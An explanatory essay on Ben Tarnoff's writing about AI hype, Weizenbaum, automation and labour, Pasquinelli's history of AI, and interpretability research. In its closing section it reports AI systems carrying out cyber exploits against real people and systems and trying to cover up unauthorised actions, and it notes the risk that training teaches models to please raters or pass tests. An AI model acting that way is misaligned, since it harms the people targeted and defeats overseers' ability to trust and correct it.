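# Ben Tarnoff on AI hype, large language models and corporate power

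## Who Ben Tarnoff is and where his ideas come from

Ben Tarnoff is an American writer on technology and politics. He is a founding editor of *Logic*, a small magazine about the tech industry, and the author of *Internet for the People* (2022), a history of the internet's privatization. With the historian Quinn Slobodian he wrote *Muskism* (2026), which treats Elon Musk as the emblem of a wider economic system. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, he has also written and spoken often about artificial intelligence. He attributes much of the AI boom to investors' need for a new product, but he thinks the technology has real substance and that nobody fully understands it. He learned to explain the tech industry partly from Karl Marx. His doubts about handing decisions to computers draw heavily on Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the first chatbot in the 1960s and later became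 a fierce critic of his own field.

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers, whereas older programs followed rules that someone wrote down. ChatGPT and similar chatbots are built on large language models. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code, mostly using these models. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches human intelligence in all areas.

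Tarnoff began as a historian of money and of San Francisco. *A Counterfeiter's Paradise* (2012) is about three early American counterfeiters and the politics and economics that each exploited. His next book, *The Bohemians*, is about Mark Twain and three other writers in San Francisco in the 1860s. The Publishers Weekly reviewer thought he reserved his real affection for the city, where he comes from. By about 2015 he felt aimless. He told Max Nelson in *A Marx for All Seasons* (2023) that he started working in tech because he needed a job, then found that he liked the work and that it gave him "a place to write from".

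*Logic* followed in 2017. According to Harvard Magazine's *Logic Is a Little Magazine That Asks Big Questions* (2017), the editors paid for it out of their savings and printed 500 copies of the first issue. Their manifesto mocked the anecdotes about company founders that communications teams feed to overworked reporters and that "explain exactly nothing". Tarnoff has made the same complaint ever since, with more theory to support it.

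### Marx and the privatised internet

Tarnoff's use of Marx is fairly modest. He described Marxism to Nelson as a set of questions rather than answers, and said he most valued its idea that "history has a structure". People make choices within constraints set by the society they were born into, and those constraints depend largely, though "not exclusively", on how that society produces the things people need. This idea is useful against the tech industry's habit of explaining its success by exceptional individuals. Tarnoff asks which social forces shaped Steve Jobs's drives and then made them so important. He and Slobodian later took the same approach to Musk. In Bateman, Tarnoff and Slobodian's *Elon Musk Is Reinventing Capitalism* (2026), Tarnoff explained that their model was "Fordism", the idea of a whole social order that twentieth-century commentators developed from Henry Ford's factories.

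He also sees how this can go wrong. He told Nelson that it is easy to become "so intoxicated with structural explanations that human beings vanish from the analysis". People act unpredictably, and ideas can develop independently. He offers no rule for how much weight to give structures, people and ideas, and says only that the answer is different every time. That makes the method hard to judge in the abstract, so it is better to look at the case he has worked out most fully, the privatisation of the internet.

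Pentagon-funded researchers devised the internet's basic protocol, a common language for separate computer networks, in the 1970s. They wanted soldiers overseas to be able to use computers in the United States. Tarnoff's example, in History News Network's *Ben Tarnoff on Building an Internet for the People*, is a jeep in Vietnam running a program on a big machine in northern Virginia. During the 1980s the network passed to the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds basic research, which built a national backbone used mainly by academics. After the web and graphical browsers arrived, far more people wanted to get online than the backbone could carry. The foundation had always meant to hand the system to companies, but this demand led it to do so sooner and more completely than planned. In April 1995 it shut down the backbone and left private carriers to run the network.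 Tarnoff stressed in *Ben Tarnoff*, a discussion on the online forum The WELL opened by its host jonl (2022), that the government attached no conditions to the handover and received no compensation.

Tarnoff told Justin Hendrix on the podcast *Internet for the People* (2022) that telecom lobbyists presented a false choice when they said at the time that only full private control could bring the internet to the masses. His evidence is a bill by Senator Daniel Inouye, which would have reserved up to 20 per cent of telecom capacity for public uses, free of charge to libraries and similar institutions. It would also have funded them to produce their own material. The lobbyists defeated the bill. It matters to Tarnoff's argument because it was an actual proposal, based on the precedent of public radio and television, so he does not have to invent an alternative.

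He traces two sorts of harm to this history. The first concerns the "pipes", the physical network. According to figures he gave in 2022, four companies held 76 per cent of American internet subscriptions, Americans paid more on average than people in Europe or Asia, and the country ranked fourteenth for connection speed, below Hungary and Thailand. The second concerns what people do online. Facebook's owners make money by collecting data and selling targeted advertising, so its engineers built it to hold users' attention, which inflammatory material does well. Tarnoff disagrees here with the anti-monopoly reformers, who want more competition, though he otherwise sympathises with them. He points out that Facebook adopted this design when it was a small company fighting for market share, and he doubts that a dozen Facebooks would spread less propaganda than one.

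Tarnoff's argument about the internet's pipes seems familiar and almost uncontroversial to critics of American broadband. He can support it by comparing the big carriers with the country's more than 900 community networks, which are owned by towns or by their users and which he says tend to offer better service for less money.

The argument about Facebook is weaker. Facebook runs on the same model in countries with fast, cheap broadband, and it isn't clear that free capacity for libraries would have stopped an advertising company from growing up alongside them. Tarnoff can reply that he uses "privatisation" to mean the spread of the profit motive into every layer of the network, not just the handover of 1995. That makes the thesis easier to defend but less specific, since the cause becomes something close to capitalism in general.

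### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

Even if the public owned the computers, there might still be things that nobody should use them for. On this question, Tarnoff draws on Weizenbaum, whom he wrote a long essay about in 2023 and discussed that year in his Tech Won't Save Us interview, *AI Criticism Has a Decades-Long History*.

Weizenbaum was a German Jew, born in Berlin in 1923, whose family left for Detroit in 1936. He helped build a computer as a student, worked on an automatic cheque-processing system for the Bank of America, and joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1963. Tarnoff admits he may be projecting himself onto Weizenbaum. Tarnoff too has worked in tech, loves computers and worries about how they are used.

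The chatbot ELIZA was simple. A user typed a sentence on an electric typewriter and the program typed a reply. Weizenbaum (1966) described the procedure in *ELIZA*. The program scanned the sentence for keywords, some of which outranked others. Each keyword had templates for splitting a sentence into parts, and each template had rules for reassembling them. For example, one template matched "you", then any number of words, then "me". Given "It seems that you hate me", the program dropped "It seems that", kept "hate", swapped the pronouns and put a stock phrase in front, which gave "What makes you think I hate you". It would have done the same with any other verb. If it found no keyword, it typed a generic remark or went back to something from earlier in the conversation.

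Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum wrote that the knowledge and insight users saw in ELIZA were "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* retells how Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The sociologist Sherry Turkle later named this tendency to credit software with understanding the ELIZA effect. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes Weizenbaum's harsher description from 1976, "powerful delusional thinking in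 quite normal people". Tarnoff is gentler, insisting that the effect does not make anyone stupid. He likens it to transference, a word Weizenbaum did not use, which is the psychoanalysts' term for the way patients put feelings about people from their past onto the analyst. According to Tarnoff, the experts bothered Weizenbaum most, including some psychotherapists who saw a future in automated therapy.

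Tarnoff also disputes the idea that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a parody of AI. Weizenbaum remembered it that way in old age, but Tarnoff thinks Weizenbaum had real hopes for conversation with computers in 1966. Weizenbaum's paper from that year partly fits both accounts. He named the program after Eliza in *Pygmalion* because users could keep improving its language, but he opened the paper by saying that he wanted to explain the program's magic away.

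### Judgement, calculation and the counter-revolution

Ten years later Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Tarnoff finds two main arguments in it: that human beings differ from machines, and that there are tasks computers should not do. The second depends on the difference between calculation and judgement. Calculation is quantitative and reaches a decision by a technical procedure, while judgement is qualitative and rests on values, which people pick up from their parents, their surroundings and the rest of their lives. According to Tarnoff, Weizenbaum thought it obscene to imagine a computer as a psychotherapist or a judge, however well it calculated, because it had not lived a human life.

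In a passage quoted in The New Republic, Weizenbaum reasoned that since no one yet knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". Read by itself, that allows for a wise computer later on. The argument from human experience rules one out, and Tarnoff adopts that argument. He said on Tech Won't Save Us that the objection had nothing to do with complexity. Large language models are extremely complex, he said, and people know how they are trained without really knowing why they do what they do. By this argument, a still more complex model would be no better qualified as a therapist, because it could not have human experiences.

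This argument may not persuade someone who cares mainly about a judge's results. They will ask whether a machine could pass fairer sentences than a tired or prejudiced human, and the machine's lack of a childhood doesn't answer that. Tarnoff addresses the question more directly with a second argument, that a procedure can weigh only what its designers built into it, so automation narrows the range of decisions anyone can reach.

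That comes from Weizenbaum's idea of instrumental reason, which he borrowed from the philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno. It means looking for the most efficient way to do something without asking what it is for. Weizenbaum's example was a proposal, during the Vietnam War protests at MIT, to ease tensions by setting up hotlines between the students and the administration. He objected that this treated a political conflict as a technical fault, when the two sides might want incompatible things that a telephone line could not reconcile. In Tarnoff's reading, people who are allowed to discuss only how to do things, and not why, will leave the established order as it is.

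Weizenbaum therefore claimed that the computer revolution was really a counter-revolution. He gave ben-Aaron an example from his own career in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (1985). As Americans wrote more and more cheques, the banks might have had to decentralise, which would have been a "social invention", but the computer arrived in time for them to avoid it. He had helped to design the computer system, and said he never thought about its social effects at the time because the work was too much fun.

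Tarnoff calls this Weizenbaum's most provocative idea, one he is "very drawn to" but struggles with. In his reading, computers let institutions automate decisions on narrow criteria, which strengthens existing hierarchies (he mentions algorithmic policing), and they encourage people to think of themselves as computers. He suspects that Weizenbaum cared more about the second effect. He struggles partly because the book takes up ideas and then drops them, so readers have to fill in the gaps. The bank example is plausible, but it has less support than Tarnoff's account of 1995, which is backed by a Senate bill. Weizenbaum said only that the banks might have had to change, and named none that was about to.

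Tarnoff is also wary of humanism, in the sense of an attachment to some idea of what is special about human beings. Such humanism has been good for business. J.C.R. Licklider, who was instrumental in winning Pentagon money for interactive computing at MIT, thought hard about human users, as did Steve Jobs in his own way, and the industry grew richer and more powerful as a result. Tarnoff does not see this as entirely bad, since he is glad not to be feeding punch cards into a mainframe. He likes Weizenbaum's plainer definition of a human being as someone with a human history, born to and raised by other human beings, in a human body. The New Republic also found a "quasi-spiritual" side to Weizenbaum's talk about the mind, so Tarnoff is choosing the part of Weizenbaum's thinking that he can use.

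The plainer definition does not rule out intelligent machines. By Tarnoff's account, Weizenbaum thought a computer might develop its own history, and through it an intelligence as foreign to people as a dolphin's. In 2023 Tarnoff used this idea to argue against what he calls AI as an ideology, the belief that computers can and should do everything humans do, and will eventually do it better. He said that if aliens landed from Mars, as he has hoped since he was a small child, he would love to ask them about language and art. But he would not ask one to be his therapist, a judge or president of the United States. He thought that if people kept that difference in mind, they might find a useful and even fascinating way of living with computers, and he was content to call this "cautious optimism".

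## Why the industry needed generative AI, and what it means for workers

ChatGPT was still new when Tarnoff said this, but it had already helped lift the tech industry out of a slump. Tarnoff (2025) traced how that happened in *The Labor Theory of AI*, a review essay for the New York Review of Books.

During the pandemic, the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates to zero, and people stuck at home spent more time and money online. The market value of the five biggest tech companies grew by over $2.6 trillion in 2020 and by almost as much in 2021. In 2022 people went back to their offline lives and the Federal Reserve raised rates to fight inflation. Amazon lost almost half its value and Meta close to two thirds. The tech-heavy Nasdaq index fell 33 per cent, its worst year since 2008. Tarnoff avoids calling this a collapse because the big firms were still larger and more profitable than before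 the pandemic. But they had no new product that could attract billions of consumers and excite investors.

Before generative AI, the tech industry had tried Web3 and the metaverse. Web3 was a plan to rebuild the internet on blockchain, the accounting technology behind Bitcoin. Venture capitalists promoted it in the hope that their start-ups would unseat the big firms, but Tarnoff says it was never useful for anything except speculation. The metaverse was Mark Zuckerberg's idea of an internet that people would enter through a virtual-reality headset. Tarnoff thought it had no practical advantage and was unpleasant to use. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had 100 million users by January, and the big companies hurried to add generative AI to everything from search engines to email.

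Tarnoff writes that the Nasdaq climbed 55 per cent in 2023, its best year since 1999. His figure appears to be for the Nasdaq-100, which covers only the exchange's hundred largest non-financial companies. *Stocks fool nearly everyone in 2023 with the S&P soaring 24%* (Troise, 2023) reports that the Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly all the shares on the exchange and is the index people usually mean by "the Nasdaq", rose just over 43 per cent, its best year since 2020. The recovery also had causes other than AI. Troise credits easing inflation, a resilient economy and the prospect of lower interest rates. Tarnoff blames rising rates for part of the slump, so he ought to give investors' hopes of a cut some credit for the rebound. (Rates were still at their highest in two decades when the year ended.) Still, shares in Nvidia, which makes the chips that generative AI runs on, rose about 239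 per cent that year, and hopes of cheaper borrowing can hardly explain that.

This is an account of hype, meaning claims about a technology that run ahead of the evidence and help to attract money and customers. In 2023 Tarnoff said that the industry needs "a perpetual supply of shiny new paradigms" to set off new waves of investment, but in the same answer he said that generative AI had more substance than cryptocurrency or the metaverse, and "all sorts of obvious use cases". He doubted that superintelligence was about to arrive, but he saw real technical sophistication.

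The failures of Web3 and the metaverse support Tarnoff. Investors badly wanted a new product then too, but their demand wasn't enough to make either succeed. That demand helps explain why so much money moved so quickly once ChatGPT appeared, but not why ChatGPT worked or why it came from a company with a few hundred employees that took the tech giants by surprise.

### Why companies buy it

Investors' excitement doesn't explain why an insurer or a hospital would pay for generative AI. Tarnoff noted in 2025 that the clear winners so far were selling "picks and shovels", the financial press's term for the equipment everyone in a gold rush has to buy. Nvidia sold chips, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon rented out computing power. It was less clear whether their customers would make money. Tarnoff cites Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, who pointed out in June 2024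 that Amazon's online bookstore succeeded because it was cheaper to run than physical shops. Generative AI is expensive to build and run, so it has to solve very important problems to be worth the price, and Covello doubted that it would.

Tarnoff replies that companies often adopt technology for other reasons. He relies on the historian David Noble, who studied why American factories switched after the Second World War to numerical control, in which coded instructions rather than a machinist's hands guide a machine tool. Noble found managers who were fascinated by automation, believed in technological progress, wanted the prestige of the cutting edge and feared falling behind their competitors. He especially emphasised labour discipline, the use of machinery to give managers more control over workers.

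Noble's list helps to explain how companies could rush into AI before anyone knew whether it would pay. But it is long enough to fit almost any decision. Managers who bought AI can be called sensible if it raises profits, and afraid of being left behind if it doesn't. Choosing between these explanations would require evidence about what managers were thinking, and Tarnoff's essay has none from the present boom. Lichtenberg (2026) offers a hint in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, noting that among IT companies in the Russell 3000, a broad American share index, more than half of those that reported third-quarter results mentioned AI and labour together in their calls with investors. Their managers may want to cut staff, or they may think investors like to hear about it.

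Controlling workers and replacing them are also different aims, and they can conflict. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the political writer Richard Hanania's list of reasons a middle manager might keep employees whose work AI could do. The first is "To have people to boss around", and another is to have someone to share the blame. Managers with these motives are no more rational than the managers Noble describes, but they would slow automation.

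### Pasquinelli and the master's eye

Tarnoff's essay reviews Matteo Pasquinelli's *The Eye of the Master* (2023), which makes labour discipline central to the whole history of AI. Pasquinelli, a philosopher at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, argues that the organisation of work, rather than the imitation of the brain, has shaped AI's inner design.

Tarnoff's argument starts with the division of labour. Adam Smith had observed that a workshop could make pins faster if each worker did only one step. The French mathematician Gaspard de Prony applied the same idea to logarithmic tables. A few experts and managers planned the job and did the difficult mathematics, while many low-ranking workers did simple addition and subtraction. The English mathematician Charles Babbage saw that a machine could take over these simple steps. In 1819 he began designing the Difference Engine, a steam-powered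 calculator, and the British government paid for the work because ships needed accurate tables to find their position. The government gave up on the project in 1842, when Babbage had built only a small prototype.

Babbage also noticed that dividing up a job saves on wages. An employer who gives the whole job to one person has to pay for someone skilled enough to do the hardest part, but if the job is split up, the employer can pay for only as much skill as each step needs. Pasquinelli (2025), in *Vectors for Workers*, argues that this makes the division of labour a way to measure people as well as to organise them. It also made workers easier to supervise, since those who had once controlled a whole craft now did small tasks under one roof. Pasquinelli thinks that Babbage's machines were built on the same principle of supervision. As production spread around the world, no factory master could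 watch all of it, and communication networks, computers and finally AI took over the supervision.

Pasquinelli connects this to modern AI through psychology. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from 1957, was the first artificial neural network. In the book's last chapter, which the art journal e-flux published, Pasquinelli writes that Rosenblatt designed it with statistical tools borrowed from psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities. Schools and the US army had long used such measurements to rank people. Pasquinelli therefore describes AI as the automation of methods for grading human skill, and expects it to reinforce the hierarchies those methods helped create.

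Tarnoff agrees that employers use computers against workers. He mentions scheduling software that gives shop and restaurant staff unpredictable hours, and "bossware" that monitors office employees, Uber drivers and long-haul truckers. But he thinks Pasquinelli goes too far in treating this as the reason computers exist, rather than as one use among many. The people who built computers in the 1940s wanted to break codes, aim artillery and do the calculations for the hydrogen bomb. The American government then spent millions on the technology, and companies adapted the results. Even the perceptron had a grant from the navy, which hoped it could learn to recognise enemy ships.

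He also points out that Babbage's engines never worked as designed, so any managerial purpose they had was presumably never realized. He says one would have to look closely at how computers changed work in the twentieth century to find out whether Babbage's ideas mattered later. But Pasquinelli skips from industrial Britain to the American AI researchers of the 1940s and 1950s.

Pasquinelli can answer part of this. His main claim is about where a machine's design comes from, and the navy could have paid for a machine whose mathematics came from testing people's skills. He also notes in the e-flux chapter that the military's own discipline of operations research combined mathematics with management. He has less to say about the army's role as an inventor. In *Vectors for Workers*, a lecture from November 2025, he sets the subject aside for lack of space and adds that, according to some scholars,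 war only speeds up technologies that already exist. But he also moves some way towards Tarnoff in the lecture, granting that his book dwelt mostly on labour and that capitalists also automate to save time, space, energy and materials, though he still considers labour the key.

Other reviewers shared Tarnoff's main doubt. Kohlbry (2024) wrote in *Marc Kohlbry reviews The Eye of the Master* that the material on the perceptron does not "concretely explain" how relations between workers and employers drive the development of AI. In New Left Review's *Unlearning Machines*, Rob Lucas called the book probably the most sophisticated attempt so far at a critical theory of these developments, but he too found the link between the perceptron and the division of labour less well developed. Like Tarnoff, Lucas warned the left against dismissing the technology, and he thought dread was a better response.

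In *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies*, his reply to Kohlbry, Pasquinelli wrote that fieldwork among workers was never the book's method. He also criticised scholars who argue from resemblance, for instance by claiming that Greek philosophy took its form from coined money. He wrote that an analogy might be a good way to begin a hypothesis but is usually no way to build a thesis. Yet in his 2025 lecture he asserts "a structural isomorphism between labour, automation, and commodity form". This sounds like the same kind of argument, and a resemblance between a neural network and a workforce doesn't show that one produced the other.

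The chapter Tarnoff found most intriguing in Pasquinelli's book links AI to the market. The free-market economist Friedrich Hayek thought that the mind worked like a market, with order arising from many small interactions and nobody in charge, and Rosenblatt acknowledged a debt to him. That influence fits awkwardly with the idea that AI descends from the factory master. Pasquinelli's explanation is that society had become too complex to manage by fixed rules, so managers needed machines that could find patterns for themselves. That may be true, but showing it would take evidence about actual managers.

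### The people who label the data

Pasquinelli's picture fits the people who prepare AI's training data much better. Tarnoff told Nelson that workers have to sort and label the data, then check the system's output so that it doesn't produce racist abuse. Most of them earn very little, and he called their conditions "downright Dickensian". In May 2023, more than 150 workers in Nairobi who had helped create ChatGPT and who maintained Facebook and TikTok voted to form a union. Tarnoff wanted journalists and organisers to pay close attention to such efforts.

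These workers have much in common with de Prony's calculators. They do many small tasks that the designers have not managed to automate, on a project that others plan. Pasquinelli's example is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where companies hire people for short repetitive jobs. It played a large part in producing ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that researchers used to train neural networks. In this case the division of labour did help make the machine, and we can identify the workers involved.

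Tarnoff was less hopeful about the industry's well-paid workers. Between 2017 and 2020, white-collar staff at Google and elsewhere had protested together over what they were building and for whom. By 2023 he doubted that a tech workers' movement still existed. Management had fired some organisers, others had burned out, and Donald Trump's departure from the White House had removed much of the urgency. About a dozen white-collar tech unions remained, the largest with more than 600 members at The New York Times. They could bargain over pay and remote work, but American labour law left them little room to raise the question of who controls the work.

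### Can the investment pay off without job losses?

Tarnoff (2026) made a starker claim in *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?*, arguing that so much money has gone into generative AI that investors can get an acceptable return "only by putting large numbers of people out of work". He thinks companies want to remove as much human labour from production as they can, but says it is unclear how far they will succeed. His firmest example is programming, which he says tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code have permanently made simpler and faster.

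He doesn't spell out his reasoning, but it seems to be that AI companies have to earn back what they spend, and businesses will pay them enough only if AI is worth more to those businesses than it costs. Wages are one of the largest costs for most businesses, so the savings must come from there. But cutting wages isn't the only way for AI to pay off, because AI companies can also earn money from consumers and advertisers, and their business customers might use AI to sell more with the same staff. Pasquinelli cites a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which automation replaces some workers but also lowers prices, which raises demand, and creates new tasks. With enough new demand and new work, AI could pay for itself without mass unemployment.

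Figures from late 2026 show how large the investment in AI is. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to 25 October was $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier, and its net income was $65.3 billion. About 93 per cent of the revenue came from data centres. According to Lichtenberg's report on Goldman's figures, companies around the world are putting more than $1 trillion into AI-related capital spending this year. But Nvidia's sales are other companies' costs, so its profits are weak evidence of whether its customers will get their money back.

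The job losses are far smaller. Goldman's economists counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. If each of those jobs cost the employer $150,000 a year, a generous estimate, the total saving would be about $31 billion a year, or roughly 3 per cent of one year's capital spending on AI. If Tarnoff is right that the returns have to come from wages, either many more people will lose their jobs or investors will be disappointed. His claim is only about what an acceptable return would require, so it is compatible with either a crash or mass unemployment.

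The count of layoffs is a poor measure in some ways, because it leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that employers don't refill, and because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. The count has also dropped sharply, from 38,579 job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. In early November the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefit was the lowest on record. Goldman estimates that construction employment connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, although those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

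The damage is easier to see in hiring. American payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected them to grow by 90,000. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, reports that a Stanford study from August found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. The effect is large, though the group is small, and it suggests that people can lose out to AI without being laid off. The layoff count leaves these people out, but Tarnoff's phrase "out of work" can include them.

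Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm said in April that, whether or not AI is replacing particular jobs, it is replacing the money for them. Companies may be cutting staff to pay for AI before it can do those people's work. That would hurt workers without producing the returns Tarnoff has in mind, because the savings would already have been spent on the equipment.

In *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, Wilkins (2026) reports that there is still little evidence that AI makes businesses more productive. He cites the workplace analytics company ActivTrak, which found that people who use AI on the job work 90 minutes more a day than those who don't. Busy people may be more likely to use AI, however. Covello's doubt from 2024 therefore remains open, even though a quarter of American workplaces now use AI. The fear of falling behind that Noble describes among managers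 could explain why businesses have adopted AI without clearer evidence that it makes them more productive.

Goldman's economists think the layoffs have only been delayed, because routine jobs such as clerk and machine operator disappeared mostly during recessions, in the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and didn't come back. They expect another year of little hiring or firing, and one of them, Joseph Briggs, estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9 per cent of workers. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects a less dramatic change, with people doing more checking and supervision around a shrinking core of tasks. The next recession should make it easier to tell who is right.

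## What he thinks language models are, and why he would restrict them

Tarnoff's remark about putting large numbers of people out of work comes from his review of Virginia Dignum's *The AI Paradox*. Dignum is a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden who has advised the European Commission and the United Nations on AI. Most of the review is about what a large language model is. Tarnoff thinks the answer has political consequences, because people who see AI as something like a car will want to regulate it like a car.

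Dignum compares today's AI to "a car without brakes or seatbelts" and points out that cars became much safer over fifty years of regulation. She wants technologists, ethicists, policymakers and communities to work out similar safeguards for AI together. She doesn't expect this to hold the industry back, because brakes allow a car to go faster, and she thinks good rules would make people trust AI enough to adopt it. She is confident because AI is an artefact that people build and therefore control. She also thinks that language models understand nothing and only simulate patterns in the text they learned from. She writes that expecting human-level intelligence from a machine is like expecting aeroplanes to lay eggs because they keep getting better at flying.

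Tarnoff replies that a language model is not much like a car. A mechanic can open up a car and see how it works, and a driver can control it. Even the people who make a language model can't say precisely why it gave a particular answer. He adds that people don't necessarily go on understanding or controlling what they make.

Tarnoff finds a better comparison in Dignum's own book, which calls language models "a cognitive Frankenstein's monster". Dignum meant that they piece together fragments of human language without understanding any of it. Tarnoff points out that Mary Shelley's monster understands a great deal. The monster teaches himself to read, loves *Paradise Lost* and kills out of hatred for the man who abandoned him. Tarnoff keeps the comparison because people built language models and trained them on an enormous amount of human writing, but the models work by mapping mathematically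 how words relate to each other, which is not how a brain works. He calls such a model "an alien of human ancestry" and "semi-obedient at best", but warns that he doesn't mean it is sentient or supernatural. He concludes that the best hope, at least for now, might be containment, by which he means restricting AI to certain spheres and functions.

The difficulty of understanding language models has become more central to Tarnoff's argument since 2023. That year, he objected to computer therapists and judges because they lack human experience, and mentioned only in passing on Tech Won't Save Us that the complexity of language models often eludes human understanding, "which is probably a problem of its own". By 2025, he was ending his essay on Pasquinelli with this problem, writing of the companies that control AI that "not even the master can see inside". In 2026, it is his main reason for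 containment.

Tarnoff's account of the aliens has also changed. In 2023 he described humans and computers as "entirely distinct", and he expected his Martians to be friendly. In the Dignum review he rejects a sharp line between humanity and technology, and says that language models have achieved "a kind of hybridity with humanness". This makes the argument from experience harder to state. If there is no sharp line, someone could say that a model trained on countless accounts of grief has picked up part of what a therapist needs. Tarnoff can answer that reading about grief is different from grieving. That is a good answer, but it relies on much of the distinction he rejects in the review.

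### How much can anyone see?

Tarnoff explained in 2025 why language models are hard to understand. He wrote that he could give someone exact directions from his house to theirs, but couldn't explain how to drive as exactly. A traditional program is like the directions, whereas a neural network has to learn from examples. He compared the methods of interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a network has learned, to reading the entrails of sacrificed sheep.

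Some interpretability researchers have been almost as harsh about their own field. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the standard methods of the time ran so many comparisons that some were bound to succeed by chance. Méloux and colleagues write that several popular interpretability methods can produce equally plausible explanations for neural networks filled with random numbers, which have learned nothing. They recommend better statistics, including tests of each explanation against serious alternatives, whereas Tarnoff's joke leaves no room for a remedy.

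Results from autumn 2026 suggest that the models are less opaque than Tarnoff thought. Researchers had mostly given up on interpreting individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, because a single neuron could respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, blames much of this on weak tools and on design flaws in an early image model. He estimates that, counting positive and negative responses separately, about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent.

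Many of the apparent oddities can be explained by how the neurons developed during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and his percentage depends on what counts as one job. A later technical paper by his colleagues, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), found that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions fit them.

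In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to a model's answer. One neuron responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Bible. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", for the program John the Ripper in the first and the author of the fourth Gospel in the second. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They tested their ideas by switching neurons off.

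Listing a model's parts and their jobs is a start, but it doesn't yet let anyone say why a model gave a particular answer, which Tarnoff said nobody could do. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, although most of those neurons had something to do with the fact. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found that bigger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word) but a larger number of them. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Another forum writer, testingthewaters (2026), regretted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that we don't know whether Goodfire's techniques work on the leading companies' private models, which worry Tarnoff most.

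Two of the best-known interpretability teams have given up, or at least postponed, trying to explain everything inside a model. In December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. In 2025 Tarnoff called the computations inside a model "simply too intricate for any human to comprehend". The teams' decisions only weakly support him, since one of Lindsey's main reasons for the change is that safety work needs interpretability now. Tarnoff's claim looks premature, but he is right that nobody understands a whole model.

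### Does an opaque machine disobey?

People can control a machine reliably without understanding how it works, just as doctors used anaesthetics safely long before anyone could explain them. Understanding doesn't guarantee control either, since a program that any engineer can read may still have a bug. Tarnoff therefore needs a reason other than opacity to call language models semi-obedient.

He may think he has one when he says that cars and aeroplanes are "deterministic systems that do what you tell them to do". But determinism isn't really the difference. Given the same text, a language model will calculate practically the same probabilities for the next word each time, and much of the variety in its answers comes from software that picks among the likely words at random. Developers can turn that randomness off, but they still can't predict how the model will respond to every request somebody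 might think of.

Tarnoff also leaves out the stage of training in which developers try to make a model obedient. He describes a language model as a system that predicts the next word, which is a fair account of how its training begins. A model trained only this way might follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore train it further. People or other models rate its answers, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Developers also train models on tasks whose results a computer can check. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes work on training its Claude models to be helpful, harmless and honest.

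Tarnoff knew that people evaluate the models' answers, since he had discussed their poor pay in Tarnoff and Nelson's 2023 interview. Including this stage of training would have complicated his image of the model as a monster. This stage makes a language model more like a tool, because people shape it for a purpose. It also introduces a new risk that the model will learn to produce what raters like or what passes a test rather than what its developers wanted.

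The review gives no example of a model disobeying anyone. It mentions people who have had psychotic breakdowns after talking to chatbots, but a chatbot could contribute to that by being too agreeable. Better evidence came later, from Lindsey, who writes that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. In October 2026 Anthropic also published a report on unintended things that Claude had done in tests and in the company's own use. "Semi-obedient" seems a reasonable description of this behavior, and would be just as reasonable if researchers could read every neuron.

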